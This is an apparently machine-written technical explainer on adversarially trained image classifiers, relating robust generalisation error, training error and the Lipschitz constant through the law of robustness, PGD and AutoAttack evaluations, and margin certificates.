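# How robust generalisation error, training error and the Lipschitz constant are related in adversarially trained networks

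## The three quantities and the question that joins them

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an attacker has altered, so that similar alterations do less damage later. It addresses a well-known weakness of image classifiers, which can assign the wrong class after a change that a person would hardly notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network without adversarial training on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack on them.

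Three quantities describe a network trained against such attacks. The training error is its average loss on the examples it learned from. The Lipschitz constant measures its steepness as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The robust generalisation error is its expected loss on new inputs when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a theorem connecting the training error with the Lipschitz constant in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, whereas experimenters mostly report the robust generalisation error. Researchers have only partly answered the question of how the three constrain one another.

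### Training against an attacker

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A regression model returns a single number, which should be close to a numerical label. Both can be written as f(x; θ), where θ stands for the p weights that training adjusts.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The perturbation radius ρ limits the size of δ, and what the limit means depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel; the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. When an allowed δ moves a correctly classified input into another class, x + δ is an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

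min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label y, and E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels. In practice the average runs over n training examples. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation.

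Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step is out of reach for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed region and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then moves every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ) )

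The projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed region back to the region's edge. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2 with a radius of 8, on pixel values up to 255. Training then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step computed on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on perturbed examples still fell steadily in their experiments.

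Whether PGD comes near the true maximum has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might still exist.

### Four errors and one gap

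Averaging the loss over either the training examples or new inputs, with or without an attacker, gives four errors.

| | Training examples | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | clean training error | clean generalisation error |
| Worst perturbation within ρ | robust training error | robust generalisation error |

We can't compute the values in the right-hand column directly, because they depend on every input the distribution could produce. Instead, we estimate them on a test set held out from training. Robust test error is the estimate of robust generalisation error.

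Robust error also depends on the choice of loss. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error, so the robust loss on one example is the largest value of (f(x + δ) − y)² within the radius. Benchmarks for classifiers count mistakes instead, so robust test error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation (including those it already gets wrong), and robust accuracy is the remaining share. With either loss, the robust error on a given set of examples is at least as large as the clean error, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation.

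The robust generalisation gap is the robust generalisation error minus the robust training error. It is easy to confuse with the error itself, and the two can rank models in opposite orders, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | 45% | 5% |
| Robust generalisation error | 50% | 40% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 5 points | 35 points |

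Model A has a much smaller gap, but Model B would still be the better choice for deployment under attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks degenerated to predicting the same class for every input. With ten equally common classes, such a network is wrong on 90% of both training examples and new inputs, so its gap is zero. A bound on the gap is therefore of little use for predicting robust test error unless we also know the robust training error.

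### Steepness, margin and noise

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

For a network with several scores, a norm replaces the absolute value on the left. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, L equals the supremum of the gradient's norm, which is the steepest slope anywhere (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). For example, f(x) = 3x has L = 3.

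The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio restricted to inputs near a given point, and it can be far smaller than L. The sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a global constant of 1/4, which it reaches at x = 0. Among inputs above 10 its local constant is below 0.00005. (Luo and colleagues found a published value of 1 for the sigmoid's global constant and corrected it, a small sign of how loosely people sometimes handle these numbers.)

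The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a margin of 2. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) starts from the score of the true class instead, so that a negative margin marks a mistake. The two definitions give the same value on correctly classified inputs. An attacker has to push the margin down to zero to change the prediction, and a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

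The noise level σ² = E[Var(y | x)] is the part of the label's variance that the input does not determine. Suppose the right label is +1 or −1 and annotators enter the wrong sign one time in ten, at random. The average label for a given input is then 0.8 or −0.8, and the variance around it is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. No function of the input can have an expected squared error below 0.36 on new examples. A network can have a lower error on the training examples by memorising their wrong labels. If its squared training error is 0.2, it is fitting below the noise level.

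### How researchers measure robust test error

A single perturbation can show that a network fails on a test image, but showing that it does not fail requires an argument about every allowed perturbation. An attack can miss failures, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the true robust error over the test set. A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given input. Counting every misclassified or uncertified input as an error gives an upper bound, because some uncertified inputs are robust.

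Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, managed to close the interval for a few small networks. Their networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output max(0, x). They wrote each unit as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable wherever the unit could be either on or off within the allowed region. A solver then searched for an allowed input on which some wrong class would outscore the right one. Given enough time, it returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. One of their subjects was an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1:

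| Measurement | Error |
|---|---|
| Clean test error | 4.02% |
| Robust error found by PGD | 9.03% |
| Exact robust error | 9.74% |
| Upper bound from the best earlier certificate | 15.41% |

PGD came close to the exact error and the older certificate was far from it, but PGD fell further short as the radius grew. For one convolutional architecture, trained to optimise certificates and not with PGD, the attack found an error of 4.11% at radius 0.1, where the exact error was 4.38%. At radius 0.4, on a network trained for that radius, it found 39.22%, where the exact error was 48.98%. So the higher maxima that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out do exist, and at large radii they cause PGD to underestimate the error substantially.

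Computing robust error exactly is slow. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors for the full MNIST test set, with networks far smaller than those that lead current benchmarks. Most published figures therefore come from attacks, and they depend on how strong the attack was. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

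Errors are worse when a defence disables the gradient that the attack follows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference of that year and found that seven relied on this effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple case. If a network's scores are very large, its probability for the predicted class rounds to one, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. For one CIFAR-10 network with this defect, an attack on the usual loss gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while a combination of different attacks gave 40.22%.

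Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make robustness evaluations more reliable. It combines two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and one MNIST model went from 64.25% to zero. For another MNIST network, a certificate guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%. The network's true robust test error therefore lies between 6.04% and 6.68%, a narrower interval than is available for most networks.

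AutoAttack has since become the standard for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the radius Mądry and colleagues used. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean test images and 75.28% under attack. Its robust test error is therefore at least 24.72%, nearly four times its clean error.

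All these percentages are averages over a test set, so they can hide a fragile minority of inputs. Jung and Szyller took 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen close to a decision boundary, and relabelled each with its runner-up class. After adversarial training, they took the relabelled images on which the network had learned the new label and searched for perturbations that would restore the old one. Within a radius of 8/255 they succeeded on 91.10% of these images, while an attack on ordinary, correctly classified inputs at the same radius succeeded on 36.82%. Wrong labels close to a boundary are almost bound to be fragile, so the contrast does not imply that ordinary images are equally fragile. The relabelling hardly changed the usual robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, so it is sensitive to exceptional regions that barely affect an average.

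### The open problem

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, the law of robustness, states that for noisy labels and a suitable distribution of inputs, any network whose training error is below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. To compare the law with real networks, they turned to MNIST experiments in which Mądry and colleagues had varied the size of the network. They noted that the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas Mądry and colleagues had measured robust generalisation error. They wrote that understanding how the three quantities interact is "a fantastic open problem".

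The comparison relies on a working assumption that a small robust generalisation error should imply both a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. This is a natural guess, but both parts of it are open to doubt. A robust test covers only inputs within ρ of real ones, and the network may be much steeper elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant may still be large. The training error need not be small either. In the example of the careless annotators, a network that ignores their mistakes has a squared error of about 0.36 on both training examples and new inputs. It generalises as well as any function can without fitting below the noise level, so the law places no constraint on its Lipschitz constant.

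The law also measures input changes in the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments measured them in the ℓ∞ norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a perturbation that shifts each of them by the permitted 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Bubeck and Sellke believed that a version of the law holds for ℓ∞ but did not prove one. Their theorem also concerns squared error, while the experiments counted misclassified digits.

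The open problem can be divided into several links: from fitting noisy labels to a large Lipschitz constant, from the Lipschitz constant to the robust generalisation error and back, and from the robust training error to the robust generalisation error. More and colleagues have tried to join all three quantities in one theorem, and how strong such a theorem can be depends on the strength of each link.

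## Why fitting noisy labels forces a large Lipschitz constant

The link from training error to the Lipschitz constant has the clearest proof of the links between the three quantities. Suppose two photographs are almost identical, but an annotator has mistakenly given one the label +1 and the other −1. A network that fits both labels must change its output by 2 over a tiny distance, which requires a large Lipschitz constant. In high dimensions, however, training inputs usually lie far apart, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit any set of labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network with too few parameters still needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit noisy labels, because a small family of functions with small Lipschitz constants is very unlikely to contain one that matches the noise.

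### The theorem and its assumptions

Take n independent examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. Consider a class of functions with one member for each setting of p parameters, such as all the networks that share an architecture. The theorem assumes that:

- the noise level σ² is positive;
- the distribution of the inputs satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do;
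- no two settings of the parameters are further apart than W;
- moving the parameters by a distance r changes the output on any input by at most Jr.

Then, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every function f in the class obeys the following rule:

if (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε, then L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √( nd / (p log(1 + 60WJ/ε)) )

The constant C depends only on how strongly the isoperimetry holds. (The full statement also includes a small term for the probability of failure and requires d to be large compared with L²σ²/ε². Bubeck and Sellke can drop this condition by giving up the factor 1/σ in the bound.) Up to the constant and the logarithm, L is at least of order (ε/σ)√(nd/p). To keep L constant, a network needs about nd parameters, d times the roughly n that suffice to fit the labels regardless of slope.

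ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level σ². For the careless annotators who enter one sign in ten wrongly, σ² is 0.36 and σ is 0.6. A network with a training error of 0.2 has ε = 0.16, so ε/σ is about 0.27. If it reproduces every label exactly, ε/σ rises to 0.6. At a training error of 0.36 the bound is zero, so, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, one could escape the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The bound also depends on the labels being noisy, because without noise the true relation between inputs and labels might be a function in the class with a small Lipschitz constant, and no lower bound on that constant could hold.

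The theorem covers every function in the class at once, so the training method makes no difference. It applies to an adversarially trained network if the network's clean training error is low enough. The theorem does not involve a perturbation radius, the robust training error or the robust test error. If the robust training error is below σ² − ε, the clean training error is too, so the theorem still applies, but the radius does not strengthen the bound. Other theorems use the robust training error in place of the clean one.

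### Isoperimetry

A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ) for all t ≥ 0.

The inequality means that a Lipschitz function on high-dimensional inputs stays close to its mean on nearly all of them. This is counterintuitive if we picture two or three dimensions. For example, let f be the first coordinate of a point drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. This function has L = 1 and can take any value from −1 to 1. But the squares of all 3,072 coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of only 1/√3072, or about 0.018. By the inequality with c = 1, f differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on at most one input in two million.

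The uniform distribution on the sphere, Gaussian data with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and uniform data on a cube of diameter 1 all satisfy the condition with a constant c. So do some curved surfaces, with the dimension of the surface in place of d. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for photographs in the same way, with an effective dimension far below the number of pixels. Allowing mixtures also helps the law apply to photographs, because images from several classes more plausibly form several concentrated clusters than one.

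### The proof

In the simplest case, the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the network has to reproduce them exactly. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its mean must be at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, f then takes the value +1 on a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n labels are +1, and f has to equal +1 on all the corresponding inputs. Since the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits the data is about exp(−nd/L²), up to a constant in the exponent.

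Now let the class contain N such functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their individual chances, an estimate that mathematicians call a union bound:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is very small unless L is at least of order √(nd / log N). A class with p parameters behaves as if it had about exp(p) members, up to logarithms, so log N is about p and the law follows: L must be at least of order √(nd / p), up to logarithms.

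For labels that are only partly noise, and for an approximate fit, the proof starts by separating the noise from the signal. Write yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and zᵢ is the noise. Expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ² + (2/n) Σ zᵢ g(xᵢ) − (2/n) Σ zᵢ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

With many examples, the average of zᵢ² is close to σ², and the average of zᵢ g(xᵢ) is close to zero because the noise has mean zero whatever the input. The last term cannot be negative. So the training error can fall well below σ² only if the network's output correlates with the noise. To make this exact, Bubeck and Sellke show that the average of zᵢ² is at least σ² − ε/6 and the average of zᵢ g(xᵢ) at least −ε/6, except with probability 2 exp(−nε²/512). Inserting these values shows that a training error of at most σ² − ε requires

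(1/n) Σ zᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ ε/4.

To bound the probability of such a correlation for one fixed function f, we split f(xᵢ) into its mean and its deviation from the mean. The mean contributes little because it is multiplied by the average noise, which is close to zero. The deviation is typically about L/√d by isoperimetry. Multiplying it by independent noise and averaging over n examples gives a quantity of typical size L/√(nd), which reaches ε/8 with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴cL²)).

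A network class has infinitely many members, so a union bound over all of them is impossible. Bubeck and Sellke therefore lay a grid, or net, over the parameters so that every function in the class is within ε/8 of some function on the net at every input. Replacing a function with its neighbour on the net changes the training error by at most ε/2, so if any network has training error well below the noise level, some member of the net does too. The net needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p members. The logarithm of this number, p log(1 + 60WJ/ε), replaces log N, and solving for L gives the bound with a factor ε in front. A refinement improves this factor to ε/σ by using the noise's typical size, σ, instead of its largest possible size, 2.

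The number of parameters thus matters only as a measure of how many distinguishable functions the class contains. A weight that a convolutional layer uses at many positions counts once. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s log p replaces p, so training a large network and then compressing it gains at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. Kumar, Luo and Sellke later refined this count for pruned networks. Their effective number of parameters includes the information about the training data contained in the choice of which weights to keep, according to Peter (2026) in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*.

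Bubeck and Sellke also apply their argument to generalisation. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can correlate with random signs on n examples. For a class of N functions with Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry limits this complexity to the order of the larger of L√(log N / (nd)) and 1/√n. Standard theory then gives the same limit for the difference between clean training error and clean generalisation error. No function has an expected squared error below σ² on new examples, so a training error of σ² − ε implies a difference of at least ε, which is too large for a class with small N and L. This version of the argument covers error on new inputs, but only unperturbed ones.

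### The size of the bound in an example

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. For a network with p = 11 million parameters,

√(nd/p) = √(153,600,000 / 11,000,000) ≈ 3.7.

If one label in ten had the wrong sign and the network fit every label, the factor ε/σ = 0.6 would lower this to 2.2. At a training error of 0.2, it would be 1.0. These slopes are modest, because points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that takes both +1 and −1 there already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

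The logarithm and the constants weaken the bound much further. In a network with D layers, J can grow like the D-th power of the number of parameters, which changes the bound to √(nd/(Dp)). With 18 layers this alone takes 3.7 down to 0.9. (Most of the effect disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate.) Peter worked out a version with every constant explicit:

L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd / (cQ)), where Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

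and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Even for purely random labels that the network reproduces exactly, and with the most favourable values W = J = c = 1, the guarantee in the example is below 0.004. With one wrong label in ten, 50,000 examples are too few for the explicit theorem to apply at all. The law is therefore informative about scaling, for instance that four times as many parameters halve the bound, and gives no useful number for a particular network of this size.

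Comparing a measured Lipschitz constant with the law also requires putting both on the same input scale. The value of 3.7 refers to inputs scaled to a length or diameter of about 1, while pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube whose diagonal is √3072, or about 55. Stretching the inputs by a factor of 55 divides every slope by 55, so 3.7 becomes 0.067 on the pixel scale.

### A function that nearly attains the bound

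Could a better proof raise the bound substantially? Up to logarithms it could not, because Bubeck and Sellke describe functions that come close to it. Let the inputs be random points on the unit sphere. In high dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to one another, so with high probability all pairs are at least 1 apart, provided that n grows no faster than a power of d. Place a smooth bump on each training input, with height yᵢ at the centre and height zero from distance 1 onwards:

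f(x) = Σ yᵢ · b(‖x − xᵢ‖), with b(0) = 1 and b(r) = 0 for r ≥ 1

At each training input every other bump is zero, so f reproduces every label, including its noise. The slope of f stays below a constant because only a few bumps can overlap at any point. Specifying f takes the d coordinates and the label of each of the n examples, so it has p = n(d + 1) parameters, which matches the order nd that the law requires for a constant L.

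The rest of the trade-off comes from smaller classes, which project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower and L rises to the order of √(nd/p). In the CIFAR-sized example, one would keep 11,000,000/50,000 = 220 of the 3,072 dimensions, and L would grow by a factor of √(3072/220) ≈ 3.7, the same figure as before. The method works for p between about n log n and nd.

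This function is not a good classifier. A new random point on the sphere lies about 1.4 away from every training input, and f is exactly zero there, so f cannot predict the point's label even if the labels follow a simple rule with a little noise. Yet f has zero training error and a small Lipschitz constant, so these two properties together do not guarantee a low error on new inputs, with or without an attacker.

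*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) constructs a network with one hidden layer of 2n ReLU units that fits any labels between −1 and 1 on n training inputs, with a Lipschitz constant below 5. Each pair of units forms a ridge near one training input. The construction requires inputs on the sphere that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which random points satisfy once the input dimension d is a sufficiently large multiple of log n.

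### Why the weights must stay bounded

The proof counts distinguishable functions, and this count depends on the limit W on the parameters. Without a limit, a single real number can encode any amount of information. For example, a numbered list of functions can approximate every Lipschitz function on a bounded region, and the only parameter can be the position on the list. This class has p = 1, yet for every data set it contains a function with a small Lipschitz constant that approximately fits the data.

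That example looks contrived, so Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with the same defect. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells. If n is at most 2^d/100, most training points are alone in their cells. There are 2^(2^d) ways of assigning +1 or −1 to the cells, and a single adjustable weight selects one of them. The output changes gradually across narrow bands between the cells, which keeps L of order d^(3/2). With high probability, some setting of the weight gives the right output on at least three quarters of randomly labelled points. With p = 1 and n close to its limit, √(nd/p) is exponentially large in d, far above d^(3/2). This does not contradict the theorem, because the weight ranges up to 2^(2^d). The logarithm of that range, which enters the bound, is of order 2^d and exceeds n, so the bound becomes trivial. The network uses a very complicated activation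 function, and Bubeck and Sellke left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, conjectured that any two-layer network with k hidden units that fits generic data perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), however large its weights. Such a network has p ≈ kd parameters, so this bound is of the same order as √(nd/p). If the conjecture holds, a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n requires about one hidden unit per training example. They proved the conjecture when n is close to d, and for polynomial activations of degree q when n is close to d^q.

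Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, obtained the conjectured rate for networks with limited weights. Their lower bound on L is inversely proportional to the Rademacher complexity of the class. If the output weights have a Euclidean norm of at most A and the weights into each hidden unit a norm of at most B, then

L ≥ (c/(AB)) · √(n/k), with c ≈ 0.007.

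Their labels are random signs, and their theorem requires a squared training error below about 0.26, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's applies to any training error below the noise level. For D layers in which the absolute values in each weight vector sum to at most B, Husain and Balle derived a lower bound of order √(n/(2B)^(2D)). It falls exponentially with depth, so a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n requires on the order of log n layers. With B = 1 and n = 50,000, the expression drops to 1 after about eight layers. The bound shrinks because the standard estimate of Rademacher complexity grows with every layer, and a small lower bound does not prove that deep networks have small Lipschitz constants. They also proved a version for the ℓ∞ norm, the usual norm in adversarial training, which adds only a factor of log(2d) to the denominator under the root.

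Shmalo proved the original conjecture for ReLU and all other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor, without any limit on the weights. The proof counts functions rather than the weights that produce them. A ReLU unit switches on along a hyperplane. At a typical point of that hyperplane, all the other units are locally linear, so the slope of the whole function jumps by that unit's coefficient. The slopes of a function with Lipschitz constant L lie between −L and L, so the jump is at most 2L. Once units that switch on along the same hyperplane are merged, L bounds every coefficient that matters, and a finite net again covers the class. This argument fails for smooth activations, because two nearly identical units with huge weights of opposite sign can add up to a function with small slopes, and there is no jump in slope from which to bound the weights. For most widths,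 the conjecture is still open for general activations, as is the version without the logarithmic factor.

### Other distributions of inputs

Isoperimetry is responsible for the factor d in the law. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, asked what remains if the inputs merely lie in a ball of radius 1. For an arbitrary distribution they replaced the isoperimetric inequality by

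P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2 · diameter² · L²) ),

which has no d in the exponent. The rest of the proof goes through and gives L of at least order ε√(n/p), in any norm. Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for a constant slope on general data. That is possible, but a weaker lower bound alone cannot establish it; one would also need gentle functions with so few parameters that fit the noise.

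Their other bound, of order ε·n^(1/d), holds for every class of functions, no matter how many parameters it has. The reasoning is the same as for the two similar photographs. As n grows, the distance between neighbouring inputs shrinks to about n^(−1/d), and noise gives many neighbours different labels. In high dimensions, inputs get close together only with an enormous amount of data. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is about 3 at d = 10 but only 1.004 at d = 3,072.

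Peter studied distributions between these extremes. For a product of Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, the isoperimetric inequality fails for every constant c, but the probability of a large deviation still falls exponentially. Peter proved that the original rate √(nd/p) still holds in this case if Q, the complexity term from the explicit bound, is at most 61n. Since Q is at least 3.87p, this allows at most about 16 parameters per training example, far fewer than the d per example needed to keep the Lipschitz constant bounded. Beyond this limit, the rate drops to about n√d/p, as Bubeck and Sellke had already indicated for such data. Peter showed that for some Laplace data with very large p, this drop is not a weakness of the proof.

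The bounds differ widely for the CIFAR-sized example:

| Assumption on the inputs | Order of the lower bound on L | Value for n = 50,000, d = 3,072, p = 11 million |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 3.7 |
| Exponential tails, p far above n | n√d/p | 0.25 |
| Inputs in a unit ball | √(n/p) | 0.067 |
| Inputs in a unit ball, unlimited p | n^(1/d) | 1.004 |

All the values omit ε, constants and logarithms. How strongly the law constrains a real network therefore depends heavily on how concentrated its inputs are, which cannot be inferred from the number of pixels.

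### Classification losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law to this case. They noticed that the original proof relies on one property of squared error: the best prediction for an input is the average label given that input. Bregman divergences, which include squared error and cross-entropy, are essentially the losses with this property. Each of these losses splits into a part for the unavoidable noise, a nonnegative part, and terms with mean zero, just as the expanded square does. Only one of the mean-zero terms involves the network's value at a random input, and isoperimetry controls it.

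For cross-entropy, the conditional entropy H(Y | X) replaces the noise level. It is the smallest expected loss any function of the input can reach. With two classes and one label in ten wrong, it is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33. A network whose average cross-entropy on the training set is 0.1 is therefore fitting noise, and its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order (ε/K)√(nd/p), where K is the number of classes and ε is now how far the training loss falls below the conditional entropy. The bound applies to the scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

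The theorem assumes that every class has a probability of at least some α > 0 for every input, and the number of examples it needs grows with the square of log α. In CIFAR-10, for example, even the clearest picture of a ship must have some chance of being labelled "frog". Uniformly random annotation errors satisfy this assumption, but errors that occur only between similar classes do not. Cross-entropy is also only a smooth substitute for the share of misclassified images that experimenters report. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses a measure tied to the decision boundary to derive a requirement of order nd for classifiers. Das and colleagues considered only fitting the training data and left the extension to robust generalisation as an open problem.

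### Enough parameters do not guarantee a gentle network

The law implies that if p is far below nd, a network that fits the noise has a large Lipschitz constant. Raising p above nd is therefore necessary, up to constants, for a small Lipschitz constant, but doesn't guarantee one. The bump construction shows that some function of that size has a small Lipschitz constant, but training may well find a different function.

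Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two simplified models that can be analysed exactly enough to settle the matter. In the random features model, a two-layer network keeps its random hidden weights and learns only the output weights. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, model replaces a two-layer network by its linear approximation around the initial weights. Both train by ordinary gradient descent on squared error until they fit every label, with no attacker. Bombari and colleagues then measured the sensitivity at a new input z,

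S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

which estimates how much the output can change when an attacker alters z by a fixed fraction of its length.

For random features, S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6), however many parameters the model has. The growth is slow, since a millionfold increase in n raises the bound only tenfold, but no amount of extra width stops it. The proof requires that n stay below about d^(3/2) and that the activation function have a non-zero average slope under a Gaussian input, as tanh does. For the NTK model with an even activation function, one that takes the same value at −u and u, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p) up to a logarithm. That matches the law, so in this model about nd parameters suffice. (Here the proof assumes at least about n hidden units and at most about d.)

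Simulations agreed with both results. With synthetic data in 1,000 dimensions and between 400 and 1,600 examples, the sensitivity of random features with tanh levelled off as the model grew, while with the even activation u² it kept falling. In the NTK model, sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times the values for u². The contrast was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The law therefore leaves out the activation function, which alone can give two networks with the same n, d and p very different slopes.

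The sensitivity is the slope at a typical new input, while the Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope anywhere. The negative result for the sensitivity also applies to L, because on inputs of length 1, a large gradient at typical inputs makes L at least as large. The positive result does not carry over, because a network with small gradients at typical inputs can be steep in places that random inputs almost never reach. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can reproduce noisy labels while its average squared gradient over the input distribution is exponentially small, if it is steep only in small regions around the training examples. Therefore, no version of the law can hold for the average slope.

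## What the Lipschitz constant says about robust test error, and what robust test error says about it

A small Lipschitz constant limits the damage an attacker can do if the network classifies its inputs correctly and by a clear margin. The converse, that a low robust test error implies a small Lipschitz constant, is false because a network can have zero robust test error and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke relied on the converse when they compared their law with the MNIST experiments.

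### A margin certificate for classifiers

Suppose a network F with Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm assigns an input x to class y. To change the prediction, an attacker must raise the score of some other class j above that of y. A perturbation of length ρ moves the vector of scores by at most Lρ. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the length of the move. The prediction therefore cannot change within radius ρ if

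margin > √2 · L · ρ

For example, a margin of 2 protects an input up to a radius of 1.41 if L = 1, but only up to 0.14 if L = 10.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for other norms. With inputs and scores both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) separately bounds the Lipschitz constant L_yj of each score difference F_y − F_j. An input is safe within a radius equal to the smallest value of (F_y − F_j)/L_yj over the other classes j. Since no L_yj exceeds √2·L, this radius is at least as large as the one from L alone.

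Every correctly classified input that meets the condition is safe, so

robust test error ≤ share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or whose margin is at most √2 · L · ρ

The remaining share is the certified accuracy. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network per image, whereas the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues took hours for a small network.

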